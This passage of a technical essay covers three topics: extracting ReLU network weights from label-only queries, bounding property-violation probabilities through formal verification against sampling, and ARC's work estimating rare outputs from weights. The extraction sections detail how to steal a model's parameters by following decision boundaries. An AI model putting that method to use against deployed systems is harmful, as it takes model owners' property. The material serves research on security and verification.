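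EDGE can miss an isolated part of the boundary. If we add the tiny positive diamond near (−1, −0.99) to the running example, the walk follows the main boundary to its end without coming near the diamond. The algorithm also works only with two inputs, and a version for more inputs would save much less. With d inputs, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so covering it at spacing ε takes on the order of ε^−(d−1) queries, compared with ε^−d for a grid. In the earlier five-input grid of boxes, staying on one flat piece would cut the number of queries by a factor of 40 but could still leave millions.

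### Skipping along the flat pieces

EDGE takes as many steps along a straight stretch of the boundary as along a curved one. The boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so anyone who knows a piece's orientation can jump to its end.

We can find the orientation of a piece from nearby boundary points. If we start from (0.667, 0.333), raise x1 by 0.01 and bisect along x2, we find the boundary again 0.01 lower, so the direction perpendicular to the piece is (1, 1). With d inputs this takes d − 1 bisections, one for each coordinate except x2. The bisections have to be precise, because with a step of 0.01, an error of 10^−6 in a boundary point becomes an error of 10^−4 in the slope. Shorter steps magnify the error further, and longer ones may go past the edge of the piece.

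We can then extend the line in the direction (1, −1) and query pairs of points, one just to each side of it. The two labels differ while the line stays on the boundary, so bisecting on the distance along the line finds the bend at (1, 0). A few hundred queries are enough to find both bends and the orientations of all three pieces, with errors far below 0.01. Following the same boundary across the square to within 0.01 would take about 1,200 queries with EDGE and about 160,000 with a grid.

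### What a bend reveals about a hidden unit

Visiting every piece is infeasible when there are exponentially many. The 20-input version of the running example has over a million pieces but only 20 hidden units, and the bends between pieces provide information about those units.

In the three-input version, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x3) − 1, the third unit switches between off and on at the plane x3 = 0, and the boundary bends wherever it crosses that plane. One bend is the segment from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and another is the ray where x1 = 1, x3 = 0 and x2 is negative. Either bend alone lies in many planes, but only x3 = 0 contains both. Bends from different units usually don't lie in a common plane, so we can also work out which bends belong to the same unit.

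The plane gives the unit's weights and bias up to a common factor. We still have to find out on which side of the plane the unit is active. Once we know the whole first layer, we can compute its outputs for any input. In the space of those outputs, each second-layer unit also switches between active and inactive at a plane, so the same reasoning applies again, one layer at a time.

Labels never determine everything about a network. The function max(x1, x2, x1 + x2) − 1 has different linear regions from the two-input running example but exactly the same boundary, and no label query can distinguish the two. This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants the boundary.

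### Reconstructing trained networks from labels

Cryptographers have used this idea to recover a network's weights. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented the first version that needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, EUROCRYPT 2025). They tested it on a classifier of small photographs with 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. The previous label-only method had handled at most four hidden units.

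In their tests, Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of all the hidden units, usually to at least 18 bits of precision (about one part in 260,000). A few thousand bends were enough for the first layer, while later layers could require millions. But they took shortcuts that a label-only observer could not. They calculated orientations from the true weights, left out the time needed to group the bends, and assumed at each layer that the earlier ones were perfectly known. The tests are good evidence that each step works on a trained network, but they did not reconstruct a network from labels alone.

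The shortcuts also leave most of the queries uncounted. For a network with 3,072 inputs, measuring the boundary's orientation on both sides of one bend takes 6,142 bisections. At 40 queries per bisection, measuring a million bends would take about 250 billion queries.

Two papers from 2026 removed some or all of the shortcuts. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* speeds up the grouping by computing an approximate weight direction for each bend and checking which directions are nearly parallel. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, versus an estimated 847 hours with the original method. On a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, the faster method used only label queries to recover the weights of the first two layers and part of the third, up to sign, with errors below 10^−10.

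In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole extraction on trained deep networks using only labels. An updated version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had already done this for an artificial network with 32 inputs. That network's weight vectors were orthogonal and each of its units was on for about half of the input points, which makes extraction easier but isn't true of trained networks.

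Ito and colleagues' main advance is a new way to infer the side of a bend on which a unit is on. Carlini and colleagues walked along the boundary in both directions from a bend, because later units tend to switch sooner on the side where the unit is on. Ito and colleagues instead compare the orientations they have already measured, which takes no further queries. With 50 bends per unit, their method was right for 506 of 510 units in one test, compared with 337 for the walking method.

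| Source | Network | Label queries | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction* | 64 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 64 | 21 million for layer 1, 1.8 billion for layer 2, 4.9 billion for layer 3 | layers 1 and 2, and 26 of 64 units in layer 3, up to sign |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 16 | 5.3 billion | all 64 hidden units |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 16 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 hidden units on digits, 95 of 96 on clothing |

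These query counts are large for such small networks. The network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons has about 13,500 parameters, so it took roughly 390,000 queries per parameter. Adding two layers increased the number of parameters by 4% and the number of queries by a factor of 20, because Ito and colleagues collected 400,000 bends instead of 20,000.

The recovered weight vectors in the hidden layers were within 0.00001 of the true ones. The reconstructions gave the same labels as the original networks on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs. Ito and colleagues suggest that numerical errors and missing units may explain the disagreements. The lowest figure came from a digit classifier for which they had recovered every hidden unit, so of these two reasons only numerical error could apply to it.

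Seeing scores would help, because the slope of the output changes wherever a unit switches, even away from the boundary. For the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, the algebraic method used 2.1 billion label queries, about 13 times as many as an earlier method that used scores. Depth is a problem even with scores. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods could not efficiently get past the third hidden layer with either scores or labels. Its method, which uses scores, recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units, and the output was accurate to within 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

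### When no query meets a unit's bend

All of these methods need to find bends for every unit that matters. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that in deep networks this can take exponentially many queries. They trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothing and measured how often each unit was on for random Gaussian inputs. In each layer, they identified the units that were on most often and least often. The chance that a random input put these units in their rarer state fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends found for a unit was proportional to the chance that two random inputs put it in different states, so units that rarely switch yield few bends.

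Missing a unit that is always off does no harm, since it contributes nothing. A unit that is always on does contribute. Consider

ReLU(x1 + 100) + ReLU(x2) − 101.

On the square from −2 to 2, the first unit is always on and the function equals x1 + ReLU(x2) − 1. Someone who leaves this unit out because they never see it switch gets ReLU(x2) − 101, which has no boundary in the square. In a deep network, the omission also causes errors in later layers. When Ito and colleagues left one always-on unit out of the ninth layer, the errors in the tenth layer's weights levelled off above zero however many bends they used.

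Their remedy is to treat such a unit as linear. While it stays on, its ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so its weights combine with those of the next layer, and the combination can be recovered from the next layer's bends. They tested this on a layer with 13 always-on units out of 256. They could not separate the 13 weight vectors, but they recovered the vectors' span almost perfectly, which is enough to reproduce the outputs.

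The repaired network is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε, where n units are almost always on, m are almost always off, and each leaves its usual state with probability at most ε. This bounds the error rate on random inputs, so the boundary remains unknown wherever one of those units switches. In the example, the repaired function is x1 + ReLU(x2) − 1, which is exactly right on the square. At x1 = −200, its boundary is at x2 = 201, but the true boundary is at x2 = 101.

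### Polynomial methods and exponential lower bounds

Polynomial reconstruction is compatible with the theorem by Berner and colleagues because the two results concern different sets of networks. Under the theorem, the number of samples needed for accuracy everywhere grows exponentially with the number of inputs when one algorithm must succeed on every network of a given architecture with limited weights, including those with a narrow bump in an unknown place. The reconstruction methods have to succeed only on networks whose bends they can reach.

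Reconstruction rests on four main assumptions:

- The observer knows the number of layers and the number of units in each.
- The weights are generic, so that, for example, no two units in the first layer switch on parallel planes.
- The observer can find enough bends for every unit that matters.
- The network accepts any input and computes with high precision.

The two results differ in whether queries can reach the bends. In a network whose only boundary surrounds a tiny bump, almost every query returns the same label, so bisection lacks the second, differently labeled input it needs to start. If the network also has an ordinary boundary elsewhere, the method can follow that boundary without ever reaching the units that form the bump. Knowing the architecture doesn't explain the difference, because the algorithms in the theorem are given it too, along with exact scores, which are more informative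 than labels. Generic weights don't explain it either, since a bump network still has a bump after a slight change to every weight.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail on a network designed to resist it and can't recover a unit that doesn't affect the boundary's shape. They consider such cases unlikely in normally trained networks. The experiments on 20-layer networks show that ordinary training can also produce units whose bends are very hard to find, though the cause there is the network's depth rather than a deliberately hidden bump.

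An observer who sees only labels can't confirm which kind of network they have. The researchers could count the missing units because they had the true weights. An observer without the weights can compare a reconstruction with the network on new inputs, but agreement on random inputs only bounds the error rate, and the observer can't tell that a bend is missing if no query has reached it.

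## Can knowledge of the weights give tighter bounds than sampling?

Someone who knows a network's weights can prove that every input in a box satisfies a property, whereas a query tests a single point. Adding up the probabilities of such boxes gives guaranteed bounds on the violation probability p. With only two or three inputs, these bounds can be far tighter than a confidence interval, especially if violations are rare. In published tests on networks with five and nine inputs, the bounds were much wider, and a modest random sample would have given a 99% confidence interval of the same width.

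### Why the exact probability is hard to compute

Soltanalian's construction turns a formula with n variables into a network whose output f is 1/6 at every corner of the cube that satisfies the formula and at most −1/6 at every other corner. If we pick a corner uniformly at random, the probability that f is positive is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. Computing this probability exactly is therefore #P-hard, because multiplying it by 2^n gives the number of solutions of the formula.

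The argument also works for inputs spread evenly over the whole cube. We put a steep ramp in front of each input, built from two ReLUs:

r(x) = ReLU(K(x − 1/2) + 1/2) − ReLU(K(x − 1/2) − 1/2).

The ramp outputs 0 or 1 except in a strip of width 1/K around x = 1/2, so it maps nearly every input to a corner of the cube. The strips fill at most n/K of the cube. If K is n·2^(n+2), they fill at most a quarter of the volume that corresponds to one assignment, so multiplying the violation probability by 2^n and rounding to the nearest whole number still gives the exact count.

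Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, study the same question on a finite grid of inputs, where the task is to count the inputs that break a property. They prove that this is #P-complete. The standard proof that verification is NP-complete produces exactly one violating input for each satisfying assignment, so it also preserves the count. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that bounding p under a uniform distribution is a version of this counting problem, so the general task is #P-hard too.

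These results concern extreme precision. With 20 variables, recovering the exact count requires an error below one part in two million. Sampling 26,500 random inputs gives an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, which is far too large to recover the count.

### Adding up boxes

Marzari and colleagues' exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check, for each box of inputs, whether any input breaks the property and whether any satisfies it. If none breaks it, the whole box counts as safe, and if none satisfies it, the whole box counts as unsafe. If the box contains both kinds, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. In their example, the network takes two coordinates, each given to two decimal places, and 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs (87.7%) break the property.

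With continuous inputs, a slanted boundary always leaves some boxes mixed, so this process would never end. Boetius and colleagues instead keep a running lower and upper bound on a probability:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the output over each box, using linear bound propagation.
3. If the bounds prove that the property fails throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound on p. If they prove that it holds throughout, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
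4. Cut the remaining boxes and repeat.

The lower bound starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1. Both are valid after every round, and the gap between them is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

In the running example, the positive class has probability p = 46.9% on the square from −2 to 2. If the square is cut into 16 unit boxes, seven are positive throughout and eight are negative throughout, apart from ties on their edges. Only the box from 0 to 1 in both coordinates is mixed, because the diagonal piece of the boundary crosses it. This gives 43.8% ≤ p ≤ 50%. Cutting the mixed box into quarters settles two and leaves two undecided, which tightens the bounds to 45.3% and 48.4%. Each further round doubles the number of undecided boxes and halves their total probability.

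Halving the gap takes more additional boxes when the network has more inputs. Near a slanted flat boundary in d dimensions, halving the side of every box halves the gap but multiplies the number of boxes that the boundary crosses by about 2^(d−1). Random sampling needs four times as many samples to halve the gap, regardless of the number of inputs. With two inputs, the number of boxes only doubles, and with three it grows as fast as the number of samples. With five inputs, halving the gap takes 16 times as many boxes, and with nine it takes 256 times as many.

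PV, a program by Boetius and colleagues, stops as soon as its lower and upper bounds prove or disprove a claim, so the bounds often don't need to be close together. For example, the claim might be that a hiring network approves disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones. If the approval rate is between 0.41 and 0.43 for disadvantaged applicants and between 0.48 and 0.50 for advantaged ones, the ratio is at least 0.41/0.50 = 0.82, which proves the claim. On an aircraft collision benchmark, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner.

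PV is guaranteed to finish if the quantity it checks isn't exactly at its threshold and ties have probability zero. The second condition excludes networks whose output is zero on a whole region, such as the running example with its last bias set to 0. Boetius and colleagues say they don't account for rounding errors in the probabilities. These errors hardly matter for a gap of 0.01, but they could matter for a probability near the limit of machine precision.

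### Cutting along the boundary

The number of boxes a method needs depends on where it cuts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to choose the cuts. Their inputs follow a normal distribution, and they call a box aligned with that distribution a probabilistic hull. When the coordinates are independent, the probability of a hull is the product of the probabilities of its sides, and each side's probability is the difference between two values of the normal cumulative distribution function.

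The method begins with one undecided box that holds more than 99.999% of the probability. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random points in the box, some drawn from the input distribution and some spread evenly.
3. If both safe and unsafe points appear, draw more and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold.
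4. Fit a regression tree to the points. The tree makes a series of cuts, each along one coordinate, that separate high outputs from low ones, and its leaves are smaller boxes.
5. Run CROWN on every leaf and label the leaf safe, unsafe or undecided.

An unlucky sample can lead the tree to make poor cuts, which leaves more boxes undecided. It can't make the bounds wrong, because a box counts as safe or unsafe only after CROWN has proved it. The outputs in step 3 are also an unreliable guide to distance from the boundary in input space, since an output can be near zero far from the boundary where the function is flat, but this too affects only efficiency.

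Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs through a ReLU network symbolically and splits a set whenever a unit can be active for some of its inputs and inactive for others. They tested both on nine of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which take five inputs, and counted an input as unsafe if the network's output was "clear of conflict". On network 1-6, their method proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output is between 0.9847 and 1.0000. ProbStar took 316 seconds and gave bounds of 0.9337 and 0.9972.

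The newer method had a smaller gap between its upper and lower bounds than ProbStar on all nine networks, but ProbStar's upper bound was tighter on eight of them and equal on the ninth. On network 1-6, ProbStar proved that the probability of an unsafe output is at least 0.28%, while the newer method proved no violations. Both intervals are guaranteed to contain the true probability of a safe output, so it must lie where they overlap, between 0.9847 and 0.9972, which is a narrower range than either tool gave alone.

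Network 1-6 is also a favourable example, because Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on it and used the best one for all nine networks. The new method's gap was about four times narrower than ProbStar's on 1-6, but only 1.1 to 2.6 times narrower on the other eight. The new method ran on a graphics card and ProbStar on ordinary processors, though the new method was also faster without parallel computing.

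Plain branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side in half, ran out of time after two hours on every network. Boetius and colleagues had proposed that rule as one option but found it less effective than choosing the side whose cut most improves the bounds. The comparison therefore shows that good cuts matter, but not that regression trees find better cuts than PV does with its more effective rule.

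Li and colleagues' second benchmark was a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden units. Their gaps on four tasks were 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65, compared with 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar. The gap of 0.65 means that boxes holding 65% of the probability remained undecided. In these tests, the program stopped cutting a box once its probability fell below 0.001, so there must have been at least 650 undecided boxes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of inputs can still overwhelm the method in the worst case.

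### The same width from random samples

The interval that holds with certainty for network 1-6 is 0.0153 wide. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 45,000 random samples give an interval of the same width with 99% confidence. The next table makes the same comparison for the narrowest and widest intervals on each benchmark.

| Task | Inputs | Certain gap | Time | Samples for an equally wide 99% interval |
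|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, network 1-6 | 5 | 0.015 | 47 s | 45,000 |
| ACAS Xu, network 3-7 | 5 | 0.076 | 386 s | 1,800 |
| Rocket lander, narrowest gap | 9 | 0.079 | 13 s | 1,700 |
| Rocket lander, widest gap | 9 | 0.652 | 34 s | 25 |

Running an ACAS Xu network once takes about 13,000 multiplications, so 45,000 runs take about 600 million, which an ordinary processor can do in less than a second. At a billion multiplications per second, 47 seconds would allow 3.6 million samples, which would give an interval 0.0017 wide.

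Raising the confidence doesn't change the comparison much. About 183,000 samples would give an interval as narrow as the certain one for network 1-6, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Sampling is clearly the better method for someone who needs only the probability, to within about a percentage point, on a network with five or more inputs.

Bounds that hold with certainty have advantages that this comparison leaves out. If the input distribution changes, every box proved safe or unsafe remains so, and we only have to recalculate its probability. A sample from the old distribution may be of little use for the new one. The boxes also show where violations can be. Every boundary point in the domain lies in an undecided box or on the edge of a decided one, so the undecided boxes enclose the boundary. The enclosure is tight only where inputs are common, because these methods stop cutting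 a box once its probability is small, however wide it is.

For rare violations, proofs can also give much tighter bounds than sampling. Interval arithmetic proved that f < 0 on the square from −0.5 to 0.4, so p is exactly zero there, which no number of samples can establish. On the square from −0.5 to 0.51, p is 1.96 × 10^−4. Two cuts at 0.49 prove that all violations lie in a corner box with sides of 0.02. Cutting that box into quarters gives 0.98 × 10^−4 ≤ p ≤ 2.94 × 10^−4, using six boxes in total. Random sampling would need about 135,000 inputs to give an interval of that width at 99% confidence.

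The proof also accounts for any second group of violations. Importance sampling missed the extra triangle that an added unit created near (−0.5, −0.5), but the box containing that triangle would fail its proof and stay undecided until further cuts isolated the violations.

This advantage depends on proving boxes safe or unsafe until they cover almost all of the probability. Proving that p is below one in a million requires the unsafe and undecided boxes together to hold less than a millionth of the probability. The published results for networks with five inputs leave far more than that undecided. On ACAS Xu network 5-3, Li and colleagues found no violations but left 2.7% of the probability undecided. About 170 random inputs without a violation would have given the same upper limit on p with 99% confidence.

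### Polytopes instead of boxes

A box that straddles the boundary contributes nothing to the bounds above, even if most of it is safe. Preimage approximation recovers some of the safe part. The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that produce it. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) approximates this set from the inside with polytopes, which are bounded shapes with flat sides.

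Linear bound propagation gives a linear function that lies below f throughout a box. Wherever that function is positive, f must be positive too, so the part of the box on that side of a straight cut belongs to the preimage. In the running example, the lower lines λz from bound propagation give, on the whole square from −2 to 2,

f(x1, x2) ≥ λ1·x1 + λ2·x2 − 1.

With both slopes at 1, this proves that f is positive where x1 + x2 > 1, a triangle with an area of 4.5. The full region where f is positive has an area of 7.5. With slopes of 1 and 0, it proves that f is positive only in the strip where x1 > 1, which has an area of 4. With both at 0, it proves nothing. Zhang and colleagues adjust the slopes to make the polytope as large as possible, and split the box where the polytope is still too small.

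Cutting the running example's input space along the two axes makes every unit stable, so the linear functions become exact. Three polytopes then fill the positive class completely and give p = 46.875%. Bounds from boxes approach this value but never reach it. A large network usually needs too many cuts for the result to be exact. Zhang and colleagues note that computing an exact preimage takes time exponential in the number of units.

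Every input in these polytopes is proved to have the property. Their total volume gives a lower bound on the share of inputs with the property, and doing the same for the opposite output gives an upper bound. Calculating a polytope's exact volume takes a lot of computation when the input has many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues estimate volumes by sampling while they refine the polytopes, so a coverage figure based on those estimates is statistical even though the property is proved for each polytope.

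### Trading certainty for speed

Some methods gain speed by allowing a small chance of error. They can fail in different ways, so each method's exact guarantee matters.

CountingProVe, from the same paper as the exact counting algorithm, gives a lower bound on the number of violating inputs. It finds some violations by sampling, cuts the input space at their median along one coordinate, and keeps one half at random. It repeats these steps until the exact algorithm can count the remaining violations, then doubles the count once for each cut. The result is correct on average because each half is equally likely to be kept.

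By Markov's inequality, the result is more than 2^β times the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe therefore divides the result by 2^β, repeats the process t times and reports the smallest answer. The smallest answer is too high only if all t answers are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 1 and seven repetitions, the reported number is a lower bound on the true count with 99.2% confidence. The method gives no upper bound, so it can show that a network is unsafe but not that it is nearly safe.

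RF-ProVe approximates a preimage with boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, fit many shallow decision trees to 20,000 labelled inputs and collect the leaves in which every input has the desired output. They then draw

n = ln(δ) / ln(R)

new inputs from each leaf and discard the leaf if any of them has the wrong output. A box in which less than a share R of the volume is correct passes this test with probability below δ. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is about 1,380. This is the zero-failure rule applied to one box at a time, so a box that passes may still contain violations.

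The stated confidence applies to each box separately. To be 99.9% confident about 1,000 candidate boxes at once, we would have to divide δ by 1,000, which doubles the number of samples needed per box. The algorithm also accepts a leaf without new samples if the leaf already contains n training inputs. That region became a leaf because its training inputs all had the same label, so they are not an independent test and the calculated confidence is too high.

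In practice the errors were small. On Rejoin, the hardest test, the target was to cover 90% of the preimage. PREMAP is a successor to Zhang and colleagues' method, and ε-ProVe is an earlier statistical method based on a single tree.

| Method | Regions | Estimated coverage | Share of volume that is wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
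| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Without the new samples, RF-ProVe's error on this task was 3.4%. The paper also proves a theorem about coverage, but the theorem assumes that the preimage is a union of boxes, which is false when the boundary is slanted. At the resolution used in the experiments, the theorem would also require more than a billion training inputs for a network with four inputs, instead of 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are better evidence than the theorem because they come from counting random test inputs.

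*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes PT-LiRPA, a method that uses samples inside bound propagation. It runs random inputs through the network, records the smallest and largest weighted sum at each hidden unit, and uses these in place of the proved limits l and u. The sampled range is never wider than the true one, so fewer units count as unstable and the final bound on the output is tighter.

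The basic guarantee is that, with confidence ψ, the final bound holds for at least a share R of the inputs in the region, but not necessarily all of them. For 300 units, with ψ and R both at 99%, the theorem requires about 309,000 random inputs per unit, or 93 million in total. Running the network on just 459 random inputs and finding no violation would also show, with the same 99% confidence, that at least 99% of inputs satisfy the property.

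Marzari and colleagues want a stronger conclusion, so they add two bounds from extreme value theory on how far the true minimum of an output can lie below the smallest sampled value. These bounds must assume something about how outputs behave near their minimum, because samples alone can't rule out a narrow spike. For example, the last hidden unit of the ten-input bump g turns on in less than one part in 10^13 of the cube, so the unit would be off in every sample. PT-LiRPA would treat it as permanently off and wrongly give the result that the network has no boundary, while ordinary bound propagation would mark the unit as unstable.

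On image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by methods that give full proofs. It also gave answers with 99% confidence on competition problems that formal verifiers had left unsolved, though these answers are useful evidence rather than proofs.

### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate a network's average behaviour directly from its weights. Estimating this from samples requires assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC wants to deduce the answer from the network's structure without ever making that assumption. It calls this mechanistic estimation, but has no formal definition of the term.

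ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how sampling and mechanistic methods differ. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would change its estimate only by the contribution of those 100 inputs, which is 100/2^n if there are 2^n possible inputs. To conclude that the average is 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

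*Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes ARC's central claim, the matching sampling principle, as a conjecture. The principle is that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as sampling. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves. It may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and its average squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² samples would achieve.

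An explanation could satisfy this trivially by containing the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must find the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and a short explanation cannot contain the answer for every c.

The conjecture is only that a good explanation exists. A stronger version is that an algorithm could build the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training.

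In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a network's weights to estimate its average output more efficiently than sampling does. Their networks have random weights, so no explanation of the weights is needed. They assume normally distributed inputs and track the distribution of the hidden units' values from layer to layer. They summarise each distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. All later cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so these later cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

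We can work through the first layer of the running example by hand. If x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) each have a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This gives f a mean of about 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202 without running the network. In deeper networks, the inputs to later layers are no longer exactly normal, so the method gives an approximation, which improves as it tracks more cumulants.

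Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², when ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. Measured by arithmetic operations, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

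The gain was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer to output 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output could represent a small probability. With as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about 1.8 × 10^−6, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. Ordinary sampling would need about 6.3 million inputs to reach that accuracy.

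These savings are in arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling. It also says that the method relies on random weights and will be much harder to extend to trained networks, because it leaves out high-order cumulants that training can make important.

### Why an accurate estimate is not a bound

The theorem bounds only the average error over random networks, so the calculation could be very inaccurate for a particular network, and its result wouldn't show this.

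In the running example with standard normal inputs, f has a mean of −0.202 and a standard deviation of 0.826. Treating f as normal gives a 40.3% probability that it is positive, but the true value is 34.1%. The approximation is poor because the method works best on wide networks, and this one has only two hidden units. Guaranteed lower and upper bounds would have contained 34.1%, however far apart they were.

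Squared error is also a weak standard for rare events. If p is 10^−9, a million samples give an average squared error of about 10^−15. Always answering zero gives 10^−18, so a method that learns nothing about the network beats sampling by this measure. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes this point about guessing zero. The relative errors that Wu and colleagues report for rare events are therefore more informative than the theorem.

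In another example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all true, and each has probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10^−18, and about 3 million samples are enough for a rough estimate. But if all three are true on the same inputs, the probability is 10^−6, and assuming independence gives an estimate a trillion times too low. We can be certain from the three separate probabilities only that the catastrophe's probability is between 0 and 10^−6.

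*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an essay by one of ARC's researchers, acknowledges that an estimate built on such assumptions can perform terribly when they fail. ARC holds that each failure has a structural reason, which an explanation could supply to the estimator. Finding that reason in a finished network may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, knowing them would be no more useful than black-box access. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms, but the essay says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to do this in even one non-trivial example.
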